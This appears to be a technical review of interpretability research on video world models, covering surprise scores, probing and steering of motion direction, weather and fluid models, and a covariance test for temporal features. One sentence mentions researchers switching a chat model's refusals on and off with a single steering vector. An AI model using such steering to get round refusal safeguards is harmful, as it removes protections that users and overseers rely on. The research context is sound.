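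*When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) tests V-JEPA 2 with a ball that falls towards either a solid platform or an opening, and then either stops at platform height or keeps falling. The ball should stop at the platform and fall through the opening, so the other two outcomes are physically impossible. V-JEPA 2 had a higher average prediction error for stopping in both cases. Anyone who tested only the opening would have reported that the model detects impossible events, but with the platform, the impossible event of the ball passing through solid matter produced the lower error.

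Labelling a clip "impossible" when its error exceeded a fixed threshold gave a balanced accuracy of 80.7% over the opening, 27.1% on the platform and 53.9% overall. This method wrongly labelled about 69% of normal clips impossible. In a separate set of videos, freezing a clip on one frame raised the average error, and shifting the colours of the whole clip lowered it.

Supplying the wrong action raised the error in three action-conditioned models, so the error does respond to dynamics. But recolouring could raise it more. In one of these models, DINO-WM, a hue shift raised the error by 0.050 and a wrong action raised it by 0.003, when both were matched for the amount of visible change.

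A high error can therefore be called "physical surprise" only under fairly strict conditions. The possible and impossible clips must differ only in their physics, and the error must be higher for the impossible clip across different motions and appearances. Using the error as an alarm also requires a threshold that still works on new scenes. V-JEPA 2 failed the last two conditions in the falling-ball test, even though linear probes on a different benchmark could tell possible from impossible clips slightly better than chance, at 57.9%.

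### Objects that go out of sight

Surprise scores are also the main evidence on whether V-JEPA 2 keeps track of hidden objects. If a red ball rolls behind a screen and comes out blue, the predictor's error can reflect the change only if information about the red ball persisted and reached the predictor. *HERA* (Yuan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used matched pairs of possible and impossible clips from IntPhys2 and counted a pair as correct if the impossible clip had the higher average error. V-JEPA 2 got 52.57% of pairs right, compared with 50% for guessing.

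They suspected that the encoder's patches from early in the clip contained useful evidence and that the predictor relied too heavily on recent ones. So they froze all of V-JEPA 2 and added a memory with 3 million trainable parameters, which stores patches from the beginning, middle and end of the visible clip and feeds selected information to the predictor. They trained the memory on the ordinary prediction task, without physics labels. Accuracy rose to 54.35%. With a fixed camera, it rose from 46.15% to 57.69% on scenes about continuous motion, and from 46.15% to 63.46% on scenes about objects keeping their properties.

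The overall gain is tiny, at nine more correct pairs out of 506 in IntPhys2's main set. Chance alone moves a score on that many pairs by about two percentage points. Yuan and colleagues also report each method at its most accurate context length, chosen separately for each subgroup, which tends to inflate the subgroup results. The memory draws only on the frozen encoder's output, so the larger gains, if they hold up, would suggest that this output contains some evidence about hidden objects that doesn't reach the prediction. Probing the later patches for an object's colour or position while it is out of sight would test this directly.

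## How V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2 represent motion

Steering a language model with one vector depends on the model representing the concept along one direction, or a few. Researchers have switched a chat model's refusals on and off this way. If video models represent motion similarly, adding the direction for "moving left" could make a model represent a right-moving ball as moving left.

Even text models don't always represent a feature as a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B arrange the days of the week and the months in two-dimensional circles, and use those circles to do calendar arithmetic. A rolling ball's direction is also an angle, so it is reasonable to guess that video models represent it with a circle too.

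In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) looked for a circular representation of motion direction in V-JEPA 2 and in VideoMAE-v2, the larger successor to VideoMAE. They found one, but editing it did not change the direction that a probe could read.

### Speed early, direction a third of the way through

Joseph and colleagues used videos from IntPhys, a benchmark of rendered scenes that contrasts possible events with impossible ones, in which objects vanish, change shape or jump from place to place. They also used a physics simulator to make videos of a single ball rolling across a frictionless floor, seen from above. The ball keeps a constant speed in 392 of these clips, which cover eight directions, seven speeds and seven starting positions, and accelerates from rest in another 280. At every layer, they averaged the activations over all patches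 and fitted linear probes.

On IntPhys, probes on the early layers score close to 50%, the same as guessing. About a third of the way through the network, accuracy jumps to between 85 and 95%. Joseph and colleagues call this stretch of layers the Physics Emergence Zone. The jump comes at the same relative depth for all three kinds of impossible event. It also appears when probes detect shuffled frames, but not when they count objects, classify everyday actions or recognise still images. So it seems specific to tasks that depend on whether a scene is coherent over time.

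In the ball clips, probes can decode speed and acceleration from early layers onwards, but direction becomes decodable only in the zone. This is plausibly because a fast ball changes more pixels per frame whichever way it is heading, so local measurements of change are enough to estimate speed, while direction requires comparing different locations.

Probes on single patches support that account. In the 24-layer version of V-JEPA 2, patches in the early layers hold only fragments of the direction signal, which a probe can partly recover by averaging over the frame. Between layers 7 and 8, individual patches start to carry enough information for a probe to read direction from just one. A probe trained on one half of the picture also begins to work on the other half. This matters because a direction probe can sometimes succeed by reading position instead, as in a test in *V-JEPA-LM* (2026)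 where the ball's first position revealed the answer.

Other groups have partly confirmed the jump. Esmati and colleagues reproduced it in V-JEPA 2 and found that physical plausibility is also easiest to decode at middle depth in video diffusion models. Punzo and colleagues probed only four depths, but their results are consistent with a rise after the first quarter of the network. Their small nonlinear probe of V-JEPA 2 scored 16% on IntPhys2 (chance level) at a quarter of the model's depth and 54% at three quarters.

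The decline after the zone is less certain. The February preprint reported that physical information peaks soon after the transition and weakens towards the output. But Punzo and colleagues got their best V-JEPA 2 score on the MVP benchmark from the final layer with each of their three types of probe. The abstract of the version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, no longer mentions the decline. It keeps the other main findings and adds a comparison with the primate visual system, where direction-selective cells in one area pool signals from more local cells.

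### Direction and plausibility barely overlap

Since direction and plausibility become readable at the same depth, the model might judge plausibility from direction. Joseph and colleagues tested this by comparing the subspaces that the two sets of probes use. If the columns of $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the subspaces, the principal angles $\phi_i$ come from the singular values of their product:

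$$\cos \phi_i = \sigma_i(Q_A^\top Q_B)$$

An angle of 0° means two subspaces share a direction, and 90° means they share none. The average angle was 69 to 75° between the subspaces for motion direction and plausibility, and 80 to 83° between those for speed and plausibility. Unrelated subspaces would give about the same angles. In a space of $d$ dimensions, a random subspace of $k$ dimensions captures on average $k/d$ of any other subspace. For motion direction, that predicts an overlap with plausibility of 6 to 13%, and the measured overlap was 7 to 13%.

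The angles rule out a shared linear readout for direction and plausibility, but not a shared computation earlier in the network. This is a narrower result than Joseph and colleagues' conclusion that the model does not reuse direction to represent plausibility. A ball that rolls left is no more plausible than one that rolls right. An unexplained change makes a clip impossible, whichever way the ball was going. A network could therefore compute plausibility by comparing directions over time and still store the result along an unrelated axis.

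### Blocking local attention

Joseph and colleagues found signs of a shared computation. In the emergence zone, some attention heads concentrate on patches close by in space and time, while others still attend to distant ones. To test whether the short-range attention matters, they set it to zero in those layers only, rescaled the remaining attention and fitted probes to the result. In this test, V-JEPA 2 received each clip as eight time steps, each with a grid of 14 by 14 patches.

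| Attention removed | Direction, $R^2$ | IntPhys, % | ImageNet, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3 | 33.7 |
| Within 7 patches | 0.93 | 62.2 | 33.5 |
| Within 3 time steps | 0.83 | 51.9 | 30.3 |
| Both, at 3 patches and 1 time step | 0.14 | 61.7 | 33.1 |

The first and last of these interventions barely change the score on ImageNet, a test of recognising objects in still pictures, so they did not damage the network as a whole. Blocking attention only within three patches leaves direction at 0.95, and blocking it only within one time step leaves it at 0.94, but blocking both, as in the last row, nearly destroys it. The network can apparently work out direction from either nearby places or nearby moments, but it needs at least one of them.

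Accuracy on the plausibility task falls to chance when the network loses attention within three time steps, while accuracy on the direction task holds up fairly well. This is a reason to doubt that one mechanism serves both tasks in the same way.

Some of these masks are also large for something called "local". Seven patches is half the width of the picture, and a mask of three time steps removes 44 of the 64 possible pairings between time steps. Joseph and colleagues varied the size of the spatial and temporal masks but did not compare them with equally large masks over distant or random patches. ImageNet is a weak control for the temporal masks, because a still picture looks the same at every time step.

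This causal evidence about mechanism links a kind of attention, in a particular band of layers, to information that probes can decode afterwards. It doesn't establish a circuit because it doesn't identify the individual heads, what each one computes, or which later components receive the result. Finding those connections would require patching individual components. No one has run the local heads alone to test whether they are sufficient.

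### A ring of neurons

To study the format of the direction signal, Joseph and colleagues modelled the activation $y$ of each unit in the MLP layers as a function of the ball's direction $\theta$:

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_{\cos} \cos\theta + \beta_{\sin} \sin\theta$$

A unit that fits this equation responds most strongly when the ball moves in one preferred direction, and less as the ball turns away from it. At layer 8 most units fit well, and their preferred directions cover the full 360°, forming a ring when plotted together. At layer 0 the preferred directions are disorganised. Speed has no comparable ring at any layer the researchers show.

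A small example makes clear why a ring is awkward for ordinary steering. Suppose a network stores direction as two numbers, $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. A ball rolling right, at 0°, has the code $(1, 0)$. To make it roll up the screen, at 90°, the code should become $(0, 1)$. Now push only along the sine axis by an amount $\alpha$:

$$(1, 0) + \alpha\,(0, 1) = (1, \alpha), \qquad \theta_{new} = \arctan \alpha$$

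With $\alpha = 1$ the angle is 45°. With $\alpha = 10$ it is 84°, but the code is then ten times its normal length, a length the rest of the network has probably never received as input. Larger values bring the angle closer to 90° but never reach it. No value of $\alpha$ can make the ball roll left, because that needs a cosine of −1 and the push leaves the cosine at 1.

Changing both numbers solves the problem, but the correct change depends on the starting direction. Going from right to up requires $(-1, +1)$, while going from left to up requires $(+1, +1)$. No single vector works for every clip, so the edit has to read the clip's current numbers and overwrite them.

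Studies of language models have found the same geometry. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) found that, on questions about weekdays, straight-line steering made the answer jump between non-adjacent days, while steering along the fitted curve moved it through the days in order. *Curveball Steering* (2026) found that straight-line steering on synthetic data got worse as the curvature increased.

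A ring of points does not necessarily mean that a model represents a continuous variable. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved an activation in equal steps around the circle of weekdays at an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days, as if the model had seven separate states. The time of day shifted the activation by at most 6.3°, compared with 44 to 60° between neighbouring days, so times such as late Monday did not fill the gap between Monday and Tuesday.

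The same doubt applies to V-JEPA 2. The rolling-ball clips contain only eight directions, 45° apart, so a smooth ring and eight evenly spaced clusters would look much alike. Clips of balls rolling at 20° or 70° would help tell the two apart.

### Forty or fifty directions

Joseph and colleagues edited only the two coordinates in the plane of the ring. This did not effectively change the decoded direction, so the ring is not the full representation of direction.

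They then counted how many separate directions in activation space carry the information. The procedure is to train a probe, remove from the activations everything that probe uses, train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until the probes fail. With $Q_k$ as a set of perpendicular unit vectors spanning the $k$-th probe's weights, each round replaces the matrix of activations $X$ by

$$X^{(k+1)} = X^{(k)} - X^{(k)} Q_k Q_k^\top$$

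Each direction probe has two outputs, sine and cosine, so each round removes two dimensions. Erasing motion direction required removing roughly 40 to 50 dimensions in the emergence zone and up to 80 near the output. Erasing the distinction between possible and impossible events required removing about 20.

These counts depend on the threshold for deciding that a probe has failed. Joseph and colleagues' table for comparing subspaces lists 136 dimensions for direction at layer 8 and 400 in the last four layers. The exact number therefore means little, but it is clearly far more than two. Speed also takes more than 15 dimensions at every layer, although it isn't circular. So the circular structure of direction explains why one dimension is too few, but something else must explain why dozens are needed.

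To steer, they stacked all the probe directions into a matrix $V$ with perpendicular unit columns and split each activation $h$ into a part inside that subspace and a part outside it. They left the outside part alone and solved for new coordinates $c^*$ that make every probe report the target angle:

$$h^* = (h - V V^\top h) + V c^*$$

Editing all the probe directions at layer 8 gave an average error under 0.5°. Editing with a single probe had almost no effect, because the average error was still over 80° and the target was about 90° away on average.

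The 0.5° error is weak evidence that the edit worked, because the edit solves for coordinates that make those same probes output the target. Joseph and colleagues ran a fairer test with a separate probe trained on different clips. Before the edit, that probe's output averaged 82.9° from the target. Editing with 20 probes reduced the error to 11.9°, but with one to five probes it stayed above 50°.

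Redundancy would produce numbers like these. Imagine that the network keeps 25 equal copies of the direction and that the separate probe averages over all of them. If an edit turns $k$ copies from 0° to 90°, the average points at

$$\theta_{read} = \arctan \frac{k}{25 - k}$$

Turning one copy moves the probe's reading by 2.4°. Turning 20 moves it to 76°, which leaves an error of 14°, not far from the 11.9° in the experiment. This toy model shows that small edits can have little effect on a probe's reading simply because the probe reads from many places at once. It doesn't test whether V-JEPA 2 itself reads from all those places.

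### A probe's reading is not a prediction

As Joseph and colleagues describe the steering experiment, they edit stored activations from layer 8 and give them to a probe. No later layer of V-JEPA 2 processes the edited activations, and the predictor isn't used. The experiment therefore shows that the subspace contains nearly everything a linear probe can use to read direction, but it doesn't test whether the edit would change V-JEPA 2's prediction of the ball's motion.

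This weakens the comparison with text. The ICML abstract describes the dozens of dimensions as "orders of magnitude more" than language models need, but the difference between fifty and one or two is closer to one order of magnitude. The two figures also measure different outcomes. Steering a language model counts as a success when the text changes, even if some probes for refusal still give the same reading. A language model might well fail a test that required every probe to change.

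A model can fail to use a motion signal that is easy to decode. In *Which Way Did It Move?* (2026), a probe on the vision encoder of a video-language model identified the direction of motion with 99.8% accuracy, and a probe on the vectors passed to the language model reached 96.5%. The complete model still failed at questions about direction.

One apparent counterexample to the high-dimensional result has a more severe version of the same weakness. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* added one vector to VideoMAE's activations at layer 5 and moved the judgement of "impossible" to 0 or 100%. The same probe supplied the vector and made the judgement, so a large enough edit was bound to change the result. The paper also reports that the vector had no effect at layers 6 to 11. Edits there can't affect a probe at layer 5, so this doesn't support the paper's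 conclusion that the physics is represented in earlier layers. The probe was only 70% accurate even without the edits, and hardly better at layer 5 than at layer 0.

A stronger test would edit the direction of motion inside the V-JEPA 2 encoder, run the remaining layers and the predictor, and compare the predicted vectors with those from a real clip of a ball rolling the new way. Similar tests on other models have needed edits in only a few dimensions. Kneifl and colleagues reversed a rolling ball in a generated video by adding a single probe direction, and Liu and Chen's small collision model followed a new trajectory after an edit in four dimensions. V-JEPA 2 may differ from both. The dozens of dimensions show how widely it spreads the information, but no one has yet measured how many must be edited to control its predictions.

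### Weather and fluids

Joseph and colleagues mention an exception in Walrus, a transformer trained on simulations of fluids and other continuous materials. Researchers can intervene in a few of its dimensions that correspond to recognisable physical phenomena. Joseph and colleagues suggest that whether a model develops compact variables depends on what it trains on and what it learns to predict.

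GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead, then takes its own forecast as input to predict further ahead. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on GraphCast's middle layer and searched the autoencoder's 4,096 features for one that marks tropical cyclones. The best feature had an F1 score of 0.48, where 1 would mean it was active exactly where the cyclones were. The best single neuron scored 0.01.

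They then multiplied that feature's activation by $1 + \gamma$ at every step of a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida, starting in August 2021. Positive values of $\gamma$ strengthened the forecast storm and negative values weakened it, with larger changes having larger effects. With changes of 5 and 10%, and with a reduction of 50%, the storm kept roughly its usual path and still died out over land. Moderate edits also preserved the physical balance between wind and pressure around the eye. An increase of 50% produced a physically impossible runaway storm.

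The outcome here is GraphCast's own forecast, which is much better evidence of control than a probe's reading. But storm strength is easier to control than direction because it can only increase or decrease, so turning one feature up or down makes sense. MacMillan and Ouellette did not try to change the storm's heading, which would be the equivalent of Joseph and colleagues' experiment. They also leave open whether the realistic winds reflect a deep concept of a hurricane or just GraphCast's ability to repair a disturbed state.

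One effective feature doesn't mean that the model stores cyclones in one place. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, examined 205 cyclones in GraphCast and calculated how many features effectively share each property. If $p_i$ is feature $i$'s share of the total match with a property, that number is

$$N_{eff} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

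This measure equals 1 if a single feature accounts for everything. It was 18.5 for the cyclone's position, 59.5 for the shape of the pressure field, and 703 for intensity, though the intensity score is loose and gives many features some credit. Information about a storm is spread over many features, even though scaling one of them is enough to strengthen the storm. The same could be true of direction in V-JEPA 2.

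Training a model on physics doesn't guarantee directions that can be used to steer it either. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026) reports an experiment on a learned fluid model's direction for enstrophy, a measure of how much a flow swirls. Pushing the model's state two standard deviations along that direction changed the enstrophy of the resulting flow by only 1 to 5%. In two of three training runs, the effect was no larger than random directions can produce, and other properties of the flow changed along with it.

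### Moving objects in Push-T

In a small public experiment, *A weekend trying to teleport objects in Yann LeCun's world model*, orikabeli tried this kind of editing on LeWorldModel, a latent-prediction model for control with only 15 million parameters. The experiment used Push-T, a simulated task seen from above in which a round arm pushes a T-shaped block to a target position. To make either the arm or the block appear somewhere else, orikabeli edited the model's encoder, then measured the result with small networks trained to read positions from the latent state. A decoder turned the edited states back into pictures as a visual check.

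Editing activations could move the arm in the model's representation. The best method fitted a regularised linear regression to predict the arm's position from activations, then shifted the activations along the regression weights. This changed the arm's measured position by 60 to 340 pixels and left the scene coherent. Steering with a difference between average activations, the usual method in text models, worked less well. Copying patch activations from another frame also worked, provided that the block had the same angle in both frames.

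Every edit that moved the block also moved the arm by nearly as much. orikabeli attributes this to the training data, in which the block only moves when the arm pushes it, so the encoder never had to learn to separate the two. This explanation is plausible but untested. The proposed check is to fine-tune the encoder on frames where the arm and block are positioned independently, then see whether an edit can move the block alone.

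orikabeli also repeated Joseph and colleagues' counting procedure and found that the arm's position spans about 21 directions of a 192-dimensional state. Yet pushing along one of them was enough to move the arm. This is the clearest sign that the number of directions a probe can read from is a poor guide to the number one has to edit, though LeWorldModel is tiny and position is not motion.

How well a probe could read a position was also a poor guide to which layer to edit. A linear probe could already read the block's horizontal position fairly well in the first of 12 encoder layers, with an $R^2$ of 0.73, but selective edits only began to work around the tenth. Because orikabeli left the predictor alone, the successful edits show only that the encoded scene changed. It is still unknown whether LeWorldModel would go on to predict a future with the arm in its new place and plan accordingly.

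## Telling a motion feature from a position feature

If a direction in activation space becomes more active as a ball rolls left across the screen, it might represent the ball's movement or only its position. A feature is static if it can be computed from a single frame, like "there is a ball near the left edge", and temporal if computing it takes several frames, like "the ball is moving left".

A probe can easily confuse the two. Suppose a model has no motion features at all, only features for the ball's horizontal position $x_t$ in each frame $t$. A linear probe that receives the activations from all $T$ frames can still output the ball's average velocity perfectly, because velocity is a weighted sum of positions:

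$$\bar{v} = \frac{x_T - x_1}{T - 1}$$

The probe does the subtraction, so a perfect score would show only that the model encodes position. Li, Ren and Shakhnarovich (2026), in *Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test*, call this the coupling problem.

Text has similar ambiguities, but they are easier to resolve. A researcher who suspects that a "France" feature only responds to capital letters can try "france" and "Spain" and see which one activates it. Motion can't be separated from position this way, because a ball moving left has to change position, and collecting more video doesn't change that. But a researcher can arrange the clips so that, on average, position doesn't predict motion.

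### Earlier comparisons

Kowal, Siam and colleagues (2022), in *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode*, tried to measure how much of a network encodes static information and how much encodes dynamic information. They restyled clips to change the colours and textures but keep the motion, and treated activations that matched between the two versions as a sign of dynamic information. They treated activations that still matched after a clip's frames were shuffled as a sign of static information. Most of the 3D convolutional networks they tested had about as many dynamic units as C2D, whose convolutions each cover a single frame.

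Kowal and colleagues concluded that the 3D networks capture little complex motion, but this result may be partly due to the measure. Restyling leaves every object where it was, so a unit that responds to position can also score as dynamic.

Static features can also score well on tasks that seem to require motion. Bagad and Zisserman (2025), in *Chirality in Action*, trained linear classifiers to distinguish opposite actions, such as folding and unfolding, in Something-Something v2 (SSv2), a dataset of short clips of people handling objects. Guessing scores 50%. DINOv2, an image encoder that processes each frame separately, reached 79.7% when they joined its frame features in order. VideoMAE reached 80.3% with its activations averaged over the clip and 85.7% with the time steps kept separate.

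The video models scored about 96% on actions that differ in horizontal movement, compared with 75% for a model that Bagad and Zisserman built on DINOv2's features. But their model gets only one summary vector per frame, which they think loses spatial detail. The gap may therefore come from poor information about position rather than a lack of motion features.

### The No-False-Positives test

Li and colleagues use clips of a white ball on a plain grey background, so the ball's position completely determines each frame. Each clip combines a movement (a list of steps from frame to frame) with a random starting position chosen independently of that movement. The starting positions are uniform over an area that extends far enough beyond the screen that, whatever the movement, the ball is equally likely to be at any point on the screen in every frame. The test needs all the clips, including those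 where the ball starts out of view and rolls in and those where it never appears.

To test a direction in activation space, they measure its activation $\psi_t$ at the patch containing the centre of the ball, and set $\psi_t$ to zero when the ball is off-screen. They then choose a property of the motion, such as speed, with value $\tau_t$ in frame $t$, and compute the covariance within each clip:

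$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (\psi_t - \bar{\psi})(\tau_t - \bar{\tau})$$

If the direction is static, the expected value of the covariance $C$ over starting positions is provably exactly zero. A mean covariance reliably different from zero therefore rules out a static feature.

The proof is short. The deviations $\tau_t - \bar{\tau}$ add up to zero over a clip, so subtracting the constant $\bar{\psi}$ makes no difference and can be dropped. Now take one fixed movement and average over all starting positions. The speeds are the same in all of these clips, so only the activations need averaging:

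$$\mathbb{E}[C] = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}[\psi_t]\,(\tau_t - \bar{\tau})$$

By frame $t$, the movement has shifted the ball by the same amount wherever it started. The range of possible positions has shifted by that amount too, but it still covers the whole screen evenly, and positions off the screen contribute zero. A static feature depends only on position, so its average activation is the same number $\mu$ in every frame. The sum is therefore $\mu$ times the sum of the deviations of $\tau$, which is zero. This holds for each movement separately, so it also holds for any mixture of movements.

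A small example shows why the off-screen starts matter. The screen is a row of four cells, numbered 0 to 3. Over three frames the ball's displacement from its start is 0, 1 and 3, so its speeds are 0, 1 and 2. The table gives the covariance with speed for three features. The first is static and has value 1 only when the ball is at cell 2. While the ball is visible, the second equals its speed and the third equals the frame number.

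| Start | Positions | Ball at cell 2 | Speed if visible | Frame number if visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −3, −2, 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 |
| −2 | −2, −1, 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 |
| −1 | −1, 0, 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 0 | 0, 1, 3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 4 | 0 | 0 | −1/3 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 5 | −1/3 | 0 | −1/3 |
| 3 | 3, 4, 6 | 0 | 0 | −1/3 |
| **Mean** | | **0** | **8/21** | **8/21** |

In each frame, exactly one start in seven puts the ball at cell 2, so the static feature's average activation never changes and its mean covariance is zero. If the ball could start only on the screen, at cells 0 to 3, there would be no start at −1 to balance the start at 2. The mean would then be −1/12, and the test would mislabel a position feature as temporal. With the full range of starts, the speed feature's mean covariance is 8/21, so the test can detect motion features.

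Replacing covariance with correlation would break the guarantee. In an example from Li and colleagues, a static feature's covariance is +1, −1/2 or −1/2, depending on where the ball starts, and the average is zero. Correlation rescales these values to +1, −1 and −1, and the average becomes −1/3.

### A feature that counts frames

The last column of the table shows a weakness in the test. A feature that only counts frames while the ball is in view has no information about motion, yet it has the same mean covariance as the speed feature, 8/21. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because Li and colleagues define a static feature as one that uses neither other frames nor the frame number, so a feature can be "not static" without encoding motion.

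Video transformers have access to the frame number. VideoMAE and TimeSformer, another video transformer in the study, add a code for each patch's place in the clip to its input vector. The problem would go away if the average speed were the same in every frame. In the example, adding the reversed movement, with speeds 2, 1 and 0, would give the frame counter a score of −8/21 on that movement, cancelling its score on the original. Li and colleagues balanced the motion properties against each other, but they don't describe balancing them against the frame number.

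### Results on video models

They made 3,000 clips of 16 frames and tested five properties: speed, horizontal velocity, vertical velocity, the size of the acceleration, and the direction of motion as an angle. They mixed the movements so that no two of these properties covaried much within clips. To show why this matters, they also built a set in which speed and acceleration rose together. On that set, 76% of the SAE features flagged for acceleration in a fine-tuned VideoMAE were also flagged for speed. That overlap could easily be mistaken for a property of the model.

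For each model, they tested every coordinate axis of the final layer and every feature of an SAE trained on that layer's activations for SSv2 clips. They used an SAE with an L1 penalty because the features of a Top-k SAE can flicker on and off between frames. They flagged a direction if its mean covariance with any of the five properties passed a significance threshold corrected for the number of directions.

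| Model | Axes flagged | SAE features flagged | SAE features testable on the ball clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMAE, fine-tuned on SSv2 | 92.1% | 109 of 6,144 | 637 |
| VideoMAE | 70.3% | 172 of 6,144 | 571 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 28.7% | 62 of 8,192 | 2,783 |
| TimeSformer, fine-tuned on SSv2 | 55.5% | 13 of 6,144 | 93 |
| DINOv2 | 0% | 0 of 6,144 | 597 |

The SAE counts are small partly because most SAE features never activate on the stimulus, a plain white ball, so the test can't assess them. Of the features it could assess, it flagged 30% in the original VideoMAE but only 2% in V-JEPA 2.

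The zeros for DINOv2 suggest that the test doesn't mistake position features for motion features, since DINOv2 encodes position and could have produced false alarms. They can't rule out the same mistake with features that count frames, because DINOv2 sees one frame at a time and isn't given the frame number. An untrained video transformer would be a useful second control, because its attention already mixes information between frames.

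In every video model, the test flagged more axes for acceleration than for any other property, often by a wide margin. Li and colleagues can't explain this, and their analysis indicates that acceleration was the hardest of the five properties to detect in their clips. One possible explanation, which nobody has checked, is that these axes encode the frame number. In the third of VideoMAE's 12 layers, the test flagged 506 of 768 axes for acceleration and 3 for speed. It would be odd for a network to compute acceleration so early and so widely with almost no trace of speed. But a code for the frame number is present from the start, and it would covary with acceleration if the average acceleration changed over the course of a clip.

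### How little motion information is enough

Li and colleagues built artificial activations with 768 dimensions so they could check results against known answers. Five directions carried the motion properties, 100 carried values that stayed constant within a clip but differed between clips, and 50 carried signals that depended on the ball's position. The activations also included some noise. They then tested directions with a known share of motion content, measured as a fraction of squared length.

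The test flagged none of the 200 directions without motion content. It flagged 2 of 20 when the share was 0.001%, and all 20 once the share reached 0.004%. In an SAE trained on the artificial activations, the test flagged 8 of the 6,144 features. Those eight had on average 58% of their squared length in the motion directions, compared with 0.3% for the rest.

This is good evidence that the statistics work, but it doesn't test how the method handles position. Each artificial position signal had a random sign in every clip, so its covariance with motion would average to zero wherever the ball started. Real position features don't have random signs, so the method relies on the off-screen starts to cancel their covariance with motion.

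Since a share of 0.004% can be enough to flag an axis, a flagged axis can still be almost entirely static. A single motion direction that runs diagonally across the coordinate axes would also cause many of them to be flagged. So the 92.1% for the fine-tuned VideoMAE means that nearly every axis carries some information beyond the current frame, not that 92.1% of the model's representation is about motion.

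### Erasing the temporal features

If the flagged features matter for recognising actions, removing them should hurt more than removing others. Li and colleagues took the decoder directions of the flagged SAE features and projected them out of every patch's activation, as Joseph and colleagues did with their probes' directions. They then measured accuracy on 1,740 SSv2 clips, ten from each of 174 action classes. For comparison, they erased the same number of features from other groups. "Low static" features showed no sign of covarying with any motion property, "intermediate" ones fell between these and the flagged features, and random ones came from everything unflagged, including features that never activated on the ball clips. The accuracies, in percent, were:

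| Model | Nothing erased | Temporal | Intermediate | Low static | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMAE, fine-tuned (109 features) | 62.9 | 57.2 | 59.5 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| V-JEPA 2 (62 features) | 68.1 | 57.8 | 55.8 | 54.0 | 56.2 |
| TimeSformer (16 features) | 49.5 | 46.0 | 43.7 | 45.5 | 49.0 |

VideoMAE was the only model in which erasing the temporal features did the most damage, by two to three points. In V-JEPA 2, erasing them did the least damage.

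A more targeted test had a similar result. It used 35 pairs of actions that differ mainly in motion, such as pushing something left or right. Erasing temporal features lowered two-way accuracy by 2.1 points in VideoMAE (compared with 0.9 for random features), 1.7 in V-JEPA 2 (compared with 2.2) and 1.1 in TimeSformer (compared with 0.1).

Clamping a single feature sometimes changed a model's answer. Li and colleagues set one feature at a time to a very large value and counted the cases in which at least half of the clips in a pair of opposite actions switched to the other label. One flagged VideoMAE feature switched the label on 67% of clips of objects that either keep spinning or stop. Over 20 pairs, the flagged features produced six such cases in VideoMAE, while an equal number of low-static features produced none. The flagged features produced five cases in V-JEPA 2 and three in TimeSformer,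 and the low-static features produced four in each. This is some evidence that temporal features have a special role in the fine-tuned VideoMAE, but the test gives no such evidence for the other two models.

### Why erasure had so little effect

Li and colleagues favour the explanation that the classifier on top of the network works out the motion itself. Like a probe, it can combine "ball at $x$ in this frame" with "ball slightly to the left in the next". They cite *Scaling 4D Representations* (2024), which trained attention-based readouts on frozen encoders, as evidence that DINOv2 can do fairly well on SSv2 in this way. The 79.7% that Bagad and Zisserman got from DINOv2's frame features also supports this explanation.

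They also consider less interesting explanations. The test may have missed many temporal features because it only detects those that covary with one of the five chosen properties. A feature for a hand closing around a cup, for example, would probably not activate on a clip of a ball. Nearly all of the SAE features do activate on SSv2, so the "static" groups may contain many temporal features that the ball clips didn't activate. The SAEs are also imperfect, explaining 59% of the variance in the fine-tuned VideoMAE's activations and 67% in V-JEPA 2's.

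The choice of layer is another reason for caution. In VideoMAE and V-JEPA 2, the erasure came after the last layer, so it tested only what the classifier uses. Earlier layers could still depend on motion features even if the classifier doesn't. V-JEPA 2's classifier is also an add-on, trained to name actions. The model's own predictor, which wasn't part of the experiment, might depend on motion features much more.

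Erasing a few directions may also leave other copies of the same information, as the probes of motion direction in V-JEPA 2 suggest.

### Why the test can't name the concept

A direction flagged for one property may be a feature for another. For example, a feature that tracks acceleration may be flagged for speed if the two covary in the clips. Balancing the clips so that they don't covary solves this case, but researchers can only balance properties they thought to include. Li and colleagues prove that no set of clips can balance velocity against every property that could in principle be separated from it. With eight time steps, at least one such property always has a covariance with velocity equal to 6/7 of velocity's variance.

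There is a more basic problem as well. Suppose a model's activation is velocity $v$ times a direction $d_v$, plus acceleration $a$ times a direction $d_a$. For any number $\alpha$, the same activation can be written as

$$v\,d_v + a\,d_a = v\,(d_v + \alpha d_a) + (a - \alpha v)\,d_a$$

On the right-hand side, the velocity direction is $d_v + \alpha d_a$, and the second property is a mixture of acceleration and velocity. Both descriptions fit every activation perfectly. The velocity direction therefore depends on which other properties the researcher chooses to list, and the researcher can't make that choice from the activations alone. The same applies to a direction found with a probe.

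### Motion direction in V-JEPA 2, reconsidered

The clips that Joseph and colleagues used to probe for motion direction don't meet the conditions of the test. Every ball started on-screen, inside a central square four metres wide. A ball rolling right at seven metres per second travels more than four metres in a clip, so it always ends up to the right of that square. A feature for "ball on the right" would therefore carry a good deal of information about direction.

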